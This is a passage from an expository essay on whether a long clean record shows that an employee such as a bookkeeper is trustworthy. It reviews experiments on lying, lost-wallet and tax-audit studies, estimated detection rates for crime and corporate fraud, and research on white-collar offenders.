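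Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, had far more data: 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. To compare studies with different prizes, they calculated how much of the possible gain from lying people took:

share taken = (average payout − honest average) / (maximum − honest average)

The first-time students in Zurich averaged 3.52 francs, when honest reports would have averaged 2.50, so they took (3.52 − 2.50)/(5 − 2.50), or 41% of the possible gain from lying. Across all the studies, people took 23%, and raising the prize from a few cents to $50 made very little difference. People also didn't cheat more when a study had them report repeatedly, so the rise among Zurich's returning students may not be typical.

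Some of this restraint comes from something other than honesty. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi let 34 students choose their own payoff without rolling a die, so that no one had to lie to get the maximum, five still took less.

*The Truth About Lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) pooled 565 experiments. In 33 studies, researchers randomly assigned people to a larger or a smaller prize. The larger prize increased lying only when one participant could profit by misleading another, and even then it didn't seem to matter how much larger the prize was. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in almost every measure, which makes the average amount of cheating uncertain.

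So on average, people cheat about as much for $50 as for $1. This shouldn't reassure the owner, because the average doesn't show that each person cheats about as much for either amount. Gerlach and colleagues note that a larger prize may tempt some people while making others more afraid of being shamed. Suppose that 30 people in 100 cheat for $1, and that for $50, ten of them become too afraid to cheat while ten others decide the money is worth lying for. The rate is still 30%, but a third of those who cheat for $50 were honest for $1.

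### When nobody can find out

Even participants who roll a die in private cannot rule out being caught, because they have only the experimenter's word that there is no hidden camera. A mind game removes this risk by asking participants to think of a number, roll the die and report whether the two matched. A camera cannot record which number they thought of.

Agne Kajackaite and Uri Gneezy reported in 2017 that cheating did rise with the prize once they removed the risk of exposure in this way. Their explanation, as Gerlach and colleagues summarise it, is that people may fear exposure more when the stake is larger. In an ordinary die-roll task, a larger prize would then increase both the temptation and the fear, and the two could roughly cancel out. If that is right, the owner can learn little from the flat average in the pooled studies, because sole signing power would increase the bookkeeper's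 temptation and reduce her fear.

Other evidence on exposure is mixed. In one version of the Zurich experiment, students took their winnings from an envelope of five coins and returned the rest. Of those who dropped the envelope anonymously into a box, so that nobody could know what they had taken, 33% kept all five coins, compared with 29% of those who left it on their desks. The difference was not significant, but taking 5 francs was little to be ashamed of, so this is a weak test of Kajackaite and Gneezy's explanation. Gerlach and colleagues found that the share of liars was about 36 percentage points lower in experiments that could trace an individual's answers than in those that could not, after adjusting for the type of task. Many of the traceable experiments had told participants that nobody was tracking them, but the participants may not have believed it.

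### What a lie costs the liar

Traditional economic theory compares the gain from a lie with the expected penalty. It predicts that everybody in a private die-roll task will claim the maximum, and most people don't. Economists have therefore added two other costs. In a simplified version, a person lies if

*G* > *c* + *s*Λ + *qL*

where *G* is the gain. The cost of the lie itself, *c*, is the discomfort of having been dishonest even if nobody ever knows. The next term is the cost of looking dishonest: Λ is the share of liars among people who make the same claim, and *s* is how much the person minds being under suspicion. The last term is the chance of being caught, *q*, multiplied by the resulting loss, *L*. In a private task *q* is close to zero.

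Abeler and colleagues tested these explanations in new experiments with more than 1,600 people. In one, participants drew from an urn and reported whether they had drawn a winner. When the share of winners in the urn went up from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied about a losing draw rose by almost 30 percentage points. A claim to have won is much easier to believe when most draws win. The lie itself was the same in both cases, so *c* can't explain the change. People also lied less when a computer recorded the draw, even though the researchers couldn't link the answers to names.

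The desire to look honest doesn't explain people's reports on its own either. If people cared only about looking honest, they would often be expected to settle on the same report, and in the 90 studies they never did. Only two of the models that Abeler and colleagues considered fitted the evidence, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to seem honest. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, likewise found more partial lies when the experimenter couldn't check the outcome. Someone who rolled a two can seem more honest by claiming 4 instead of 5, but only if nobody knows what they rolled.

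A workplace offers many chances to make false claims that raise little suspicion. A bookkeeper can pad a $40 taxi fare on an expense form, for example, because it looks like everyone else's. A payment of $100,000 to an unknown supplier is harder to explain, at least while someone else reads the accounts.

How far small-scale honesty predicts large-scale honesty depends heavily on whether *c* grows with *G*. Suppose one bookkeeper would feel $500 worth of guilt about a theft of any size, and another would feel $1.20 worth for every dollar she took. Neither would take $20 from petty cash. If nobody could catch or suspect them, the first would take $100,000 and the second would not. An owner who had watched both around the petty cash for ten years could not tell them apart.

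### Lost wallets

The best evidence that guilt does grow with the sum comes from *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019). Research assistants took 17,303 wallets to banks, hotels, post offices, museums and police stations in 40 countries. They handed each wallet to someone at the counter, said they had found it in the street, and left. Each was a transparent case containing a key, a shopping list and business cards with the supposed owner's e-mail address. Some also contained $13.45 in local money, adjusted for purchasing power.

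Staff contacted the owner about 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, where the researchers also tried wallets with $94.15, the rate was 46% with no money, 61% with $13.45 and 72% with $94.15. When the researchers asked members of the public to predict the results for the United States, only 18% thought the rate would rise with the money, and the average forecast fell from 73% for a wallet without money to 55% for one with $94.15. Academic economists did somewhat better, with 29% predicting a rise and an average forecast that fell only from 69% to 66%.

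Fear of getting caught doesn't seem to explain why people were more likely to return wallets with more money. Security cameras, bystanders and American state laws on lost property didn't meaningfully change the effect of the money. The wallets that the researchers collected still held more than 98% of their money, so people weren't returning the wallet and keeping the cash. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it contained. Concern for the owner also mattered. People were 9.2 percentage points more likely to try to return a wallet with $13.45 and a key, which is valuable only to its owner, than one with the same money and no key.

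The comparison between $13.45 and $94.15 is more useful than the one with empty wallets. Someone who ignores an empty wallet may just be lazy, whereas both of the other wallets had cash to steal. Even so, a receptionist with a stranger's wallet is in a different position from a bookkeeper with a firm's account, because the wallet had a named owner who would obviously miss it. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, also points out that the person handing in the wallet had apparently just chosen not to keep it, which may have prompted the receptionist to be honest too. In the three countries where researchers tested the largest sum, 28% of the wallets containing it still went unreported.

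An employer could try to increase the guilt directly by having staff sign a promise to be honest. In seven studies with 7,566 participants, Zickfeld and colleagues found that such oaths cut the odds of dishonesty by about a fifth. If 30% of people would otherwise cheat, that would bring the figure down to about 25%. (A well-known paper claiming that people report more honestly when they sign at the top of a form instead of the bottom has been retracted.)

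### Income that nobody else reports

Tax returns involve much larger sums and real penalties. In Denmark, employers and banks report most of what people earn directly to the tax authority, but the authority knows about some income, such as small-business profits, only if the taxpayer declares it. *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, a working paper by Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010), used a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom the authority picked at random for a thorough audit.

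The auditors found that people had evaded tax on 0.3% of the income that third parties had reported, but on 37% of the income that nobody else had reported. Third parties had reported about 95% of all income. By these figures, Danes hid roughly 2% of their income, and nearly nine-tenths of what they hid came from the 5% of income that third parties had not reported.

A Danish employee with a perfect tax record is therefore much like the bookkeeper whose payments are countersigned. The record would look almost the same whether or not the employee was willing to cheat. But the contrast doesn't prove that the same employee would hide 37% of the profits if they ran a business, because people who are willing to evade tax may be more likely to start businesses.

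The rest of the experiment avoids that problem, because the authority chose at random whom to audit and whom to warn. People who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the following year, presumably because they now thought the authority was more likely to catch them. Letters threatening an audit also increased declared income, and increased it more when they stated a higher probability of an audit. The published version of the study, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), uses the same audits and letters.

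Alstadsæter, Johannesen and Zucman (2017), in *Tax Evasion and Inequality*, found that tax evasion rises steeply with wealth even in Scandinavia, where most people comply. The rich have better opportunities to evade as well as higher stakes, so this is not clear evidence that high stakes corrupt people. The paper explains the pattern by the supply of services that help people evade tax. When amnesties reduced evasion, there was no sign of displacement into legal tax avoidance among the former evaders.

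### Certainty and severity

The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed the research on deterrence, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime much more consistently than the severity of the punishment. Offenders therefore don't seem to behave as the simple economic model predicts. In that model, an employer can deter theft equally well by raising the chance of detection or the penalty. For example, a 50% chance of losing $100,000 and a 5% chance of losing $1 million should deter a thief equally, because both cost $50,000 on average.

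One reason may be that being caught does harm beyond the official penalty. Suppose the bookkeeper has a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would cost her $50,000, and she would pay another $50,000 to avoid the disgrace. The expected cost of stealing is $10,000. Doubling the penalty raises it to $15,000, but doubling the chance of detection raises it to $20,000, because it doubles the risk of both the penalty and the disgrace. Another reason may be that impulsive people give little weight to a prison sentence years away, as Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory would suggest.

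The Danish letters fit this research, but they varied the probability of an audit and not the size of the fine, so they can't show which matters more. They do suggest that the owner should have the bank send its statements to someone other than the bookkeeper. This works like an employer's report to the tax authority, and would probably deter the bookkeeper more than a warning about prosecution in her contract.

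### From $50 to $200,000

The largest prize in Abeler and colleagues' 90 studies was $50. In the ACFE's survey, the median loss from frauds by employees with more than ten years' service was $200,000, 4,000 times as much. Embezzlers often take the money in instalments, which makes the comparison a little unfair, but someone who took $200,000 in 40 instalments would still be stealing $5,000 at a time, 100 times the largest prize in the studies.

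Abeler and colleagues think that raising the stakes further is unlikely to make everybody lie as much as possible. That seems a safe prediction for $100, but their data can't support it for $100,000. Each extra dollar lowered the share of the possible gain that people took by 0.5 percentage points when they compared different studies, but raised it by 0.3 points when they compared prizes within the same study. Extending these estimates in a straight line from the average of 23% gives implausible results. The first implies that cheating would disappear if the prize went up by $47, and the second that everyone would cheat as much as possible if it went up by $255.

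The wallet experiments have the same limitation. Guilt grew faster than temptation between $13.45 and $94.15, but it may not keep doing so for larger sums. A bank clerk can do without $94, but if the bookkeeper owes $80,000 and is about to lose her house, $100,000 would clear the debt. No experiment has put anyone in that position, and researchers are unlikely to be allowed to try. The evidence on sums that large therefore has to come from people who stole them, mostly those who were caught.

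## How much misconduct an official record misses

The first calculations for the bookkeeper used two invented figures for the share of thefts her firm would detect, a tenth and four-fifths. Since the 1940s, researchers have tried to measure how much misconduct goes unrecorded, mostly by asking people what they have done. If only criminal convictions count as a record, the detection rate for common property crimes is usually well below a tenth.

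### From the act to the file

A theft has to pass several steps to reach someone's criminal record. Somebody must notice it and report it to the police, the police must work out who did it, a prosecutor must bring a charge and a court must convict. The conviction must also still be on file when an employer checks. Here is what might happen to 100 thefts:

| Step | Share that gets through | Thefts left |
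|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices | 80% (assumed) | 80 |
| Somebody tells the police | 30.5% | 24.4 |
| The police identify the thief | 17.4% | 4.2 |
| A prosecutor brings a charge | 80% (assumed) | 3.4 |
| A court convicts | 81.9% | 2.8 |
| The conviction is still on file | 90% (assumed) | 2.5 |

The reporting rate comes from Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, and covers property crimes against American households. The third figure is the share of reported property crimes that American police counted as solved, from the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026). The CPS, the national prosecuting service, published the conviction rate, which covers prosecutions of all kinds in England and Wales in early 2026. The chain is only illustrative because it mixes two countries, but nearly all crimes can be lost by the end even if no single step loses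 nearly all of them.

Most of the loss comes at the second and third steps. Victims may not report a crime because they fear reprisals, think it trivial or expect the police to do nothing. Thefts that are reported often go unsolved. In England and Wales, the police closed 69.4% of theft cases in the year to March 2026 without identifying a suspect and brought a charge in 9.1%, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026).

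Official records miss a smaller share of violent crime than of property crime. Americans reported 60.2% of violent crimes other than simple assault, and the police solved 47.4% of the violent crimes they knew about, so roughly 29% were both reported and solved. For property crime, the figure is about 5%.

The bookkeeper's thefts would probably drop out at an earlier stage, because she keeps the ledger where somebody would have to notice them. If the firm did notice, it might dismiss her quietly to avoid embarrassment. Its own files would then record the thefts, but her next employer would find nothing in a criminal records check.

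### Admissions and convictions in South London

Researchers can measure the whole gap between misconduct and convictions by asking people what they have done and then looking up their convictions. The Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development has followed 411 boys from a working-class area of South London since 1961–62, when they were eight or nine. Most were chosen by including every boy of that age at six state primary schools. The researchers interviewed them nine times, most recently at 48, and searched criminal records up to age 61, by which time 178 (43%) had a conviction.

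Farrington, Bergstrøm and Jolliffe (2023), in *Childhood predictors of successful self-reported delinquents*, compared admissions with convictions for five crimes committed between the ages of 10 and 18:

| Crime | Boys who admitted it | Boys with a conviction for it | Offences admitted per conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 19.9% | 11.0% | 9.3 |
| Theft of a vehicle | 20.2% | 12.0% | 8.8 |
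| Theft from a vehicle | 19.6% | 5.1% | 20.4 |
| Shoplifting | 46.8% | 4.9% | 86.4 |
| Vandalism | 28.9% | 2.5% | 76.2 |
| Any of the five | 63.6% | 22.8% | 23.9 |

About 4 offences in 100 led to a conviction. The rate was 11 in 100 for burglary and vehicle theft together, which Farrington and his co-authors class as serious, and fewer than 2 in 100 for the other three offence types. Pereira and Farrington (2019) found that more than half of the men who never had a conviction admitted to fraud at some point up to age 48.

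In *Scaling up from convictions to self-reported offending*, Theobald, Farrington and colleagues followed 506 boys in Pittsburgh from age 13 to 24 and counted 22 admitted offences for every conviction, a ratio similar to the London one. The two ratios are close partly by chance, because the Pittsburgh figure covers theft and violence, while the London one leaves out violence and includes a lot of shoplifting. Of the 323 Pittsburgh boys who admitted an offence, 150 had no conviction.

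### Whether people tell the truth about their crimes

These ratios depend on how accurately people report their own offences. Researchers usually check this by seeing whether people admit offences the researchers already know about. Farrington (2001), in *What Has Been Learned from Self-Reports about Criminal Careers*, reports that at 14 the London boys admitted 91% of the offences for which they had convictions, or 81% under a stricter matching rule. At 18 they described 53% of such offences accurately, played down 34%, exaggerated 7% and left out 6%.

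Boys' admissions of burglary predicted later burglary convictions, which is a harder test of self-reports. Among boys with no burglary conviction by 18, 20% of those who had admitted a burglary were convicted of one by age 32, compared with 2% of those who had denied it. So the interviews revealed real differences that official records had missed. Admissions also predicted later convictions for vehicle theft, assault and several other offences, but not for shoplifting.

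Adults are less forthcoming about their offending. At 32, nearly half of the men who had earlier admitted a given type of offence said they had never committed it. In a separate survey of 433 British adults, only 10 of the 26 with convictions admitted having one. In the Cambridge Study's adult interviews, which covered two five-year periods, the men admitted seven acts of vandalism, fewer than the eleven for which courts had convicted them in those years. The study's lower adult ratio of 15.6 offences per conviction may therefore partly reflect concealment. Surveys also miss some of the worst offenders, because people with convictions are harder to find and interview.

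Other errors make offending look more common than it is. In a New York survey published in 1947, 99% of adults admitted at least one offence, and church ministers admitted an average of eight. The researchers conceded that a technical offence could be fairly harmless. People also disagree about what counts as an offence. One London boy denied vandalism although he had been convicted of breaking up a fence for firewood at a pop festival.

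There were nine admitted offences per conviction for serious crimes and 24 overall, a figure inflated by shoplifting. The lower ratio is probably a better guide for an owner worried about theft from the firm's account, although neither ratio comes from a workplace.

### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Company executives are unlikely to confess to fraud in an interview, so *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen instead. Andersen audited about a fifth of America's large listed companies in 2001. It collapsed soon after a scandal broke late that year at one of them, the energy company Enron. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists, investors and short-sellers (who profit when a share price falls) were looking too.

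Suppose that a share *F* of companies were committing fraud before the scandal, whoever audited them. Among companies with other auditors, a share *F* × *d* come to light, where *d* is the normal detection rate. If the extra scrutiny exposes every fraud among Andersen's former clients, the share there is simply *F*. Dividing the first by the second gives

*d* = share of other companies exposed / share of Andersen's former clients exposed

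and nobody needs to know *F*. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001, so the companies could not have been behaving better because they expected the scrutiny.

Dyck said in the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds* that the former Andersen clients had three times as much detected fraud as other companies. The best estimate of *d*, the share of fraud that is detected, is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). Applying this rate to securities fraud, the paper estimates that 10% of large listed companies commit it in an average year. "Fraud" here means serious alleged misrepresentation. Most of the companies settled out of court, so nobody proved intent.

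The estimated detection rate of 0.33 could be too high or too low. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at Andersen's former clients, the rate would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 0.26. Dyck and colleagues accept this and call their figure an upper bound. But if those clients had been one and a half times as likely as other firms to commit fraud, the rate would be about 0.5.

To check for this, the researchers compared the two groups in 1998–2000 on eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. Four of the measures count misconduct that came to light, so they would not detect a group that was more dishonest and better at hiding it. The other four are more convincing because they are warning scores calculated from published accounts and don't depend on anyone having caught the company.

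The one-third detection rate for corporate fraud isn't directly comparable with the London boys' 4%, because the two rates count different things. A corporate fraud can run for years and involve hundreds of false entries, any of which might expose it, whereas a shoplifter's trip to a shop is over in minutes. Large listed companies also have outside auditors and analysts watching them, while a small firm's bookkeeper may have only the owner.

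### Who is being watched

If Dyck and colleagues are right that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the former clients' records looked three times as bad in 2003 because people had examined those companies more closely. Anyone comparing the two groups' records that year would have wrongly concluded that the former clients had been more dishonest.

Suppose two bookkeepers each steal five times in ten years. One works for a firm that detects 30% of thefts and the other for a firm that detects 5%. The first has an 83% chance of acquiring a record and the second has a 23% chance, so an employer who prefers the applicant with the clean record is mostly selecting for lax auditing at the applicant's previous firm.

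Police records have this problem on a large scale. The *Criminal Justice System Statistics Quarterly* (2026) for England and Wales warns that recorded crime depends partly on police activity and recording practices, and the ONS, Britain's statistics office, says some police figures are better indicators of police activity than of crime trends. Drug possession is the clearest case because it has no victim to report it, so whether someone acquires a record depends heavily on whether an officer searches them.

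In Pittsburgh, 62% of the Black boys who admitted offences had convictions, compared with 42% of the white boys. That gap alone doesn't prove unequal treatment, because the two groups may have committed different numbers or kinds of offences. A study of 808 young people in Seattle partly addressed this by accounting for how often people said they had offended, and found that being African American still predicted an official charge for violent and drug offences. Researchers still disagree about whether everyone admits offences equally freely. An earlier Seattle survey found that Black males reported a much smaller share of their officially recorded offences than white males did, but several other studies found no such difference.

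Family background was linked to whether boys who offended were convicted, even in the London sample, which was almost entirely white. Among boys who admitted offences, 61% of those whose parents had no convictions had none themselves by age 26, compared with 29% of those with a convicted parent. The link held after Farrington and colleagues allowed, in broad categories, for how serious and how frequent the boys' offences were. They suggest that some parents are better able to persuade the authorities to be lenient. The police may also have kept a closer watch on families they already knew.

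### Why a clean record still counts for something

Even so, people who offend often or seriously are more likely to have a record, because each offence is another chance to be caught and the police put more effort into serious ones. Among the London boys, 25% of those who admitted one to three crimes had a conviction of some kind by age 26, compared with 88% of those who admitted 30 or more.

The same data show what a clean record was worth. Of the 387 boys with full interviews, 242 had no conviction by 26. The table compares those 242 with the whole group:

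| What the boy had admitted by 18 | All boys | Boys with no conviction by 26 | Likelihood ratio of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the five crimes | 36% | 48% | 1.6 |
| No burglary or vehicle theft | 72% | 88% | 2.8 |
| Fewer than 30 crimes | 87% | 98% | 5.7 |

An employer who inferred from a clean record that a young man had never stolen or vandalised anything would have been wrong more often than not. An employer who inferred only that he was not a prolific offender would have been right 98% of the time, but most of that accuracy comes from the base rate, since 87% of all the boys were not prolific offenders. These boys also had plenty of opportunities to offend, unlike a bookkeeper whose partner countersigned everything.

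### Measured detection rates and the bookkeeper

The measured rates can now replace the invented ones. Suppose, as before, that 90% of bookkeepers are trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy one has 250 opportunities to steal in ten years and takes 2% of them, or about five.

| Source of the detection rate | *d* | Chance that an untrustworthy bookkeeper's record stays clean | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she is trustworthy |
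|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chain of 100 thefts | 0.025 | 88% | 1.13 | 91.1% |
| London boys, all five crimes | 0.042 | 81% | 1.23 | 91.7% |
| London boys, serious crimes | 0.11 | 57% | 1.74 | 94.0% |
| Large listed companies | 0.33 | 19% | 5.2 | 97.9% |

With the first two rates, ten years without a conviction barely change the owner's initial estimate of 90%, even though this bookkeeper had real chances to steal throughout.

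The last row overstates how much a clean record shows, because it gives each of the five thefts its own one-in-three chance of coming to light. Dyck and colleagues estimated the chance of exposing a whole fraud, however many false entries it involved. If the bookkeeper's five thefts were all part of one scheme, such as payments to the same invented supplier, she would have about a 67% chance of keeping a clean record. The likelihood ratio would then be about 1.5, and the owner could be about 93% confident in her.

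## Were white-collar offenders distinguishable before they offended?

Even with measured detection rates, the owner could infer fairly little from ten clean years about whether the bookkeeper would steal. Embezzlers might still have differed from honest colleagues in other ways an employer could have noticed. Many criminologists doubt this because they think most white-collar offenders are conventional people who faced a crisis or an opportunity.

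### Sutherland's respectable criminals

In *White-Collar Criminality*, Sutherland (1940) attacked the standard theory of the time, which blamed crime on poverty and the troubles that go with it. Criminologists had based that theory on people in courts and prisons, and less than 2% of those sent to prison each year came from the upper class. Sutherland argued that business and professional people often broke the law too, but seldom ended up in a criminal court. In a short series of embezzlements known to one insurer, the victims did not prosecute in 90% of cases, because prosecution would have made it harder to get their money back. When several Chicago banks gave all their employees lie detector tests, the results indicated that 20% had stolen from the bank, and confessions supported almost all of those results.

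In Sutherland's account, white-collar offenders usually came from good homes and were "seldom problem children". They learned to break the law from colleagues after taking a job in a business where everyone did it. If so, an owner deciding whether to trust a bookkeeper would learn more by asking where she used to work than by asking what she was like at school.

Sutherland gave no figures on offenders' childhoods, however. He also defined "white-collar" to mean respected and socially accepted, so his offenders looked respectable partly by definition. Four-fifths of the Chicago bank employees had apparently stolen nothing, although many of them must have had similar colleagues and opportunities to those who stole.

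### Cressey's embezzlers

Sutherland's student Donald Cressey interviewed more than 120 imprisoned embezzlers for his 1953 book *Other People's Money*. He concluded that trusted people steal only when they have a financial problem they feel unable to share with anyone, see that they could secretly solve it by abusing their position, and find a way to justify doing so (Vintti's *Donald Cressey in the Modern Lens* reproduces his hypothesis). For example, a bookkeeper with gambling debts might tell herself that she is only borrowing the money.

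Fraud examiners later turned these conditions into the "fraud triangle" of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation, which has become a standard part of their training. *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey’s Fraud Triangle* (2021) reports that 8,584 studies and papers refer to the triangle, but questions its practical value to investigators.

Cressey interviewed no honest employees, so he could not say how many of them also had a secret debt, a chance to steal and a ready excuse. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 trusted employees steal, and that all ten meet these three conditions. If a tenth of the 990 honest employees also meet them, then 109 people do in total, and only about one in eleven of them is a thief.

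He also studied only people who had taken their jobs in good faith. That left out anyone who had planned to steal from the start, such as the patient bookkeeper of the strategic view, so his interviews can't show that most embezzlers are honest people who gave way under pressure.

Klenowski and Copes (2013), in *Looking Back at Other People's Money*, tested Cressey's hypothesis on a later group of offenders. They found strong evidence that offenders justified their crimes to themselves, but less evidence of unshareable problems. They suggested that such problems had become less important since Cressey's day. These problems may never have been as important as he thought, since a prisoner explaining a theft has good reason to mention a desperate situation.

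### Offenders in the federal courts

Better evidence on offenders' pasts comes from a study that began at Yale. The researchers randomly sampled 30 people convicted of each of eight white-collar crimes in each of seven American federal court districts between 1976 and 1978, and added everyone convicted of securities or antitrust offences in the rest of the country. They read the reports that probation officers had written for the sentencing judges. For *White Collar Crime and Criminal Careers*, Weisburd, Waring and Chayet (1993) then obtained FBI arrest records up to about 1990 for 993 of these offenders.

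Most of the offenders were neither rich nor poor, but they varied a great deal by type of crime:

| Crime | Average age | Median assets | Unemployed | Had an earlier conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust offences | 53 | $200,000 | 0% | 8% |
| Securities fraud | 44 | $57,500 | 3% | 25% |
| Tax fraud | 47 | $49,500 | 12% | 37% |
| Bribery | 45 | $45,000 | 18% | 18% |
| Credit fraud | 38 | $7,000 | 24% | 46% |
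| False claims | 39 | $4,000 | 25% | 45% |
| Mail fraud | 38 | $2,000 | 25% | 41% |
| Bank embezzlement | 31 | $2,000 | 3% | 22% |

The antitrust offenders, many of whom owned or ran companies, fit Sutherland's description well, but the people convicted of credit fraud, false claims and mail fraud mostly don't. Whether white-collar criminals are conventional people therefore depends a good deal on which crimes count as white-collar.

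The bank embezzlers are the most similar to the bookkeeper, and more than a fifth of them had an earlier conviction. They may have had fewer convictions than the fraudsters because banks turned away applicants with records, or because they were younger and had less time to be convicted.

Probation officers reported an earlier arrest for 43% of the whole sample. The FBI's files showed one for only about a third, but the arrests they missed were mostly for minor matters such as traffic violations and bad cheques. Almost 90% of the ordinary criminals in the Yale study had been arrested before.

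These figures refute the old assumption that white-collar offenders hardly ever have a criminal record. They don't show that the offenders differed from law-abiding people, because the study didn't include any for comparison. A record isn't necessarily unusual, since 43% of the working-class London boys in the Cambridge Study had been convicted by age 61.

### Crisis responders and opportunity takers

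About half of the 993 offenders had no other arrest, before or after. Weisburd and colleagues divided most of these people into two types. "Crisis responders" broke the law under financial or personal pressure, much as Cressey described. One was a bank teller with four children who embezzled $1,200 when she was about to be evicted. "Opportunity takers" were under no such pressure but had an unusual chance to make money. One had spent 18 years as a post office clerk before becoming a full-time stock trader during a boom, when everyone around him seemed to be getting rich.

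Offenders with more arrests were often "opportunity seekers", who looked for chances to commit fraud. One, a graduate engineer, took $425,000 from 62 investors in a scheme he ran from home, and the police later arrested him three times for grand theft. The 16% of the sample with six or more arrests were mostly "deviance seekers", whose white-collar crime was one offence in a long and varied record. One man with 12 arrests, including for burglary and drug offences, was in the sample because he had submitted a false claim for travel to drug treatment.

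These types describe offenders after conviction, so an employer could not have used them beforehand. Before a first arrest, an opportunity seeker has the same police record as someone who will later offend in response to a crisis. Opportunity seekers also tended to claim in court that they had faced a crisis, and the researchers mostly had to rely on probation officers' judgement of whether to believe them. Piquero and Benson (2004), in *White-Collar Crime and Criminal Careers*, use the phrase "punctuated situational offending" for a mostly law-abiding life interrupted by offences in particular situations. An employer who met such a person during a law-abiding stretch would see few warning signs.

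But some offenders with no other arrest had given warning signs. A 19-year-old in a bank's mail room stole $250,000 worth of securities and bonds. The FBI had no other arrest on file for him, but his school could have told the bank that it had suspended him for stealing cheques and mail from other students.

### Why most fraudsters have clean records

The ACFE's 2026 survey of 2,402 cases in 143 countries found that 88% of fraudsters had never been charged with or convicted of fraud, and only 4% had an earlier fraud conviction. The ACFE correctly concludes that criminal record checks would not have prevented most of the frauds, but this doesn't mean that records are useless.

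Suppose 1,000 people apply for bookkeeping jobs and 100 of them have a record of fraud. If hired, 10% of those with a record would steal, compared with 2% of the rest. The table compares what happens if employers ignore records or reject nine in ten of the applicants who have one.

| | Employers ignore records | Employers reject most people with records |
|---|---|---|
| Employees with a record | 100 | 10 |
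| Employees without a record | 900 | 900 |
| Thieves with a record | 10 | 1 |
| Thieves without a record | 18 | 18 |
| Share of thieves with no record | 64% | 95% |

In both cases, an employee with a record is five times as likely to steal as one without, but most thieves have no record because most employees don't have one. When employers screen people by record, the share of thieves with no record rises to 95%, although the screening prevents nine thefts.

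To find out how well a criminal record distinguishes fraudsters from honest colleagues, researchers would need to compare the two groups in the same jobs, and the ACFE has no data on honest colleagues. If 1% of honest colleagues had a fraud conviction, compared with 4% of the fraudsters, a conviction would be a serious warning because fraudsters would be four times as likely to have one. The absence of a conviction would still provide almost no reassurance, with a likelihood ratio of 99/96, or 1.03. If 4% of honest colleagues had a conviction too, a record wouldn't help an employer distinguish between the groups.

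ASIS International's *Fraud Prevention Background Checks* (2026) reports that employers ran background checks on 64% of fraudsters before hiring them, and that 88% of those checked passed. About 56% of all the fraudsters had therefore passed a check, and about 8% were hired even though a check had turned up a warning sign.

Many frauds also never result in a criminal record. The victims in the survey reported 54% of the cases to the police, and 72% of those reports led to a conviction, so roughly 39% of these known frauds ended in conviction. Among organisations that didn't go to the police, 51% thought internal discipline was enough and 35% feared bad publicity.

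An employer's own files can reveal more. About 15% of the fraudsters had been punished for fraud at work before, and about two-thirds of those, or roughly one fraudster in ten, had been punished by the organisation they went on to defraud.

### Rank, access and losses

The survey's figures on rank suggest how much opportunity matters. Ordinary employees caused a median loss of $50,000, managers $125,000, and owners and executives $475,000. This is partly because senior people's frauds lasted longer, with a median of 23 months for owners and executives and 8 for ordinary employees. But senior people also seem to have stolen faster, since dividing the median losses by the median durations gives about $21,000 a month for owners and executives and $6,000 for ordinary employees.

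Median losses also rose with length of service, starting at $50,000 for people in their first year. Both patterns fit the opportunity view, since access usually increases with rank and service, but neither shows who is likely to steal. Each investigator also described only the largest case they had recently handled.

### Does low self-control explain white-collar crime?

Gottfredson and Hirschi expect white-collar criminals to have low self-control, like other criminals, and so to commit as wide a range of crimes and get into as much other trouble. They reject the idea that white-collar criminals are a special kind of offender.

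The criminologists Michael Benson and Elizabeth Moore tested this prediction in 1992, using probation officers' reports on people sentenced in eight federal districts in the 1970s. According to Weisburd and colleagues, almost 40% of Benson and Moore's white-collar offenders had been arrested at least once before. Some had been in as much trouble as typical street criminals, but a large majority had been in significantly less. Benson and Moore concluded that the theory could not explain most white-collar crime and was wrong to dismiss differences in motive.

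Gottfredson and Hirschi could reply that bank embezzlers should be compared with honest bank employees, not with street criminals. Someone with ten arrests and a drug problem is unlikely to get a job in a bank, so embezzlers will look more conventional than burglars regardless of why people embezzle. Their theory implies that embezzlers have less self-control than honest bank employees, and a comparison with street criminals can't test that.

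The opportunity seekers are harder for the theory to explain. Weisburd and colleagues describe them as willing to break the law but capable of considerable self-control. An engineer who finishes a degree, sets up companies and sends reassuring statements to 62 investors is not acting on impulse.

### Executives' private lives

Studies of company executives come closer to the right comparison because everyone in them got the same kind of job. *Executives' “off-the-job” behavior, corporate culture, and financial reporting risk* (Davidson, Dey and Smith, 2015) found that chief executives and finance chiefs with a legal record were more likely to commit fraud. An early draft of the paper put the probability of fraud about 120% higher at firms whose chief executive had a record, according to Accounting Today's *Executives’ Off-the-Job Behavior Could Indicate Fraud*. Dey (2022) says that even minor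 traffic tickets among chief executives are linked to fraud and other risky conduct.

This supports the propensity view, since a speeding ticket has nothing to do with access to a company's accounts. But a clean record offers limited reassurance. Suppose a fifth of chief executives have a record, and fraud occurs at 11% of their firms and 5% of the others. A board that knew nothing about a candidate's past would put the risk at 6.2%, and learning that the record was clean would lower it only to 5%. About two-thirds of the frauds would still happen under chief executives with clean records. The link between records and fraud may also be weaker than it looks if regulators watch executives with a record more closely.

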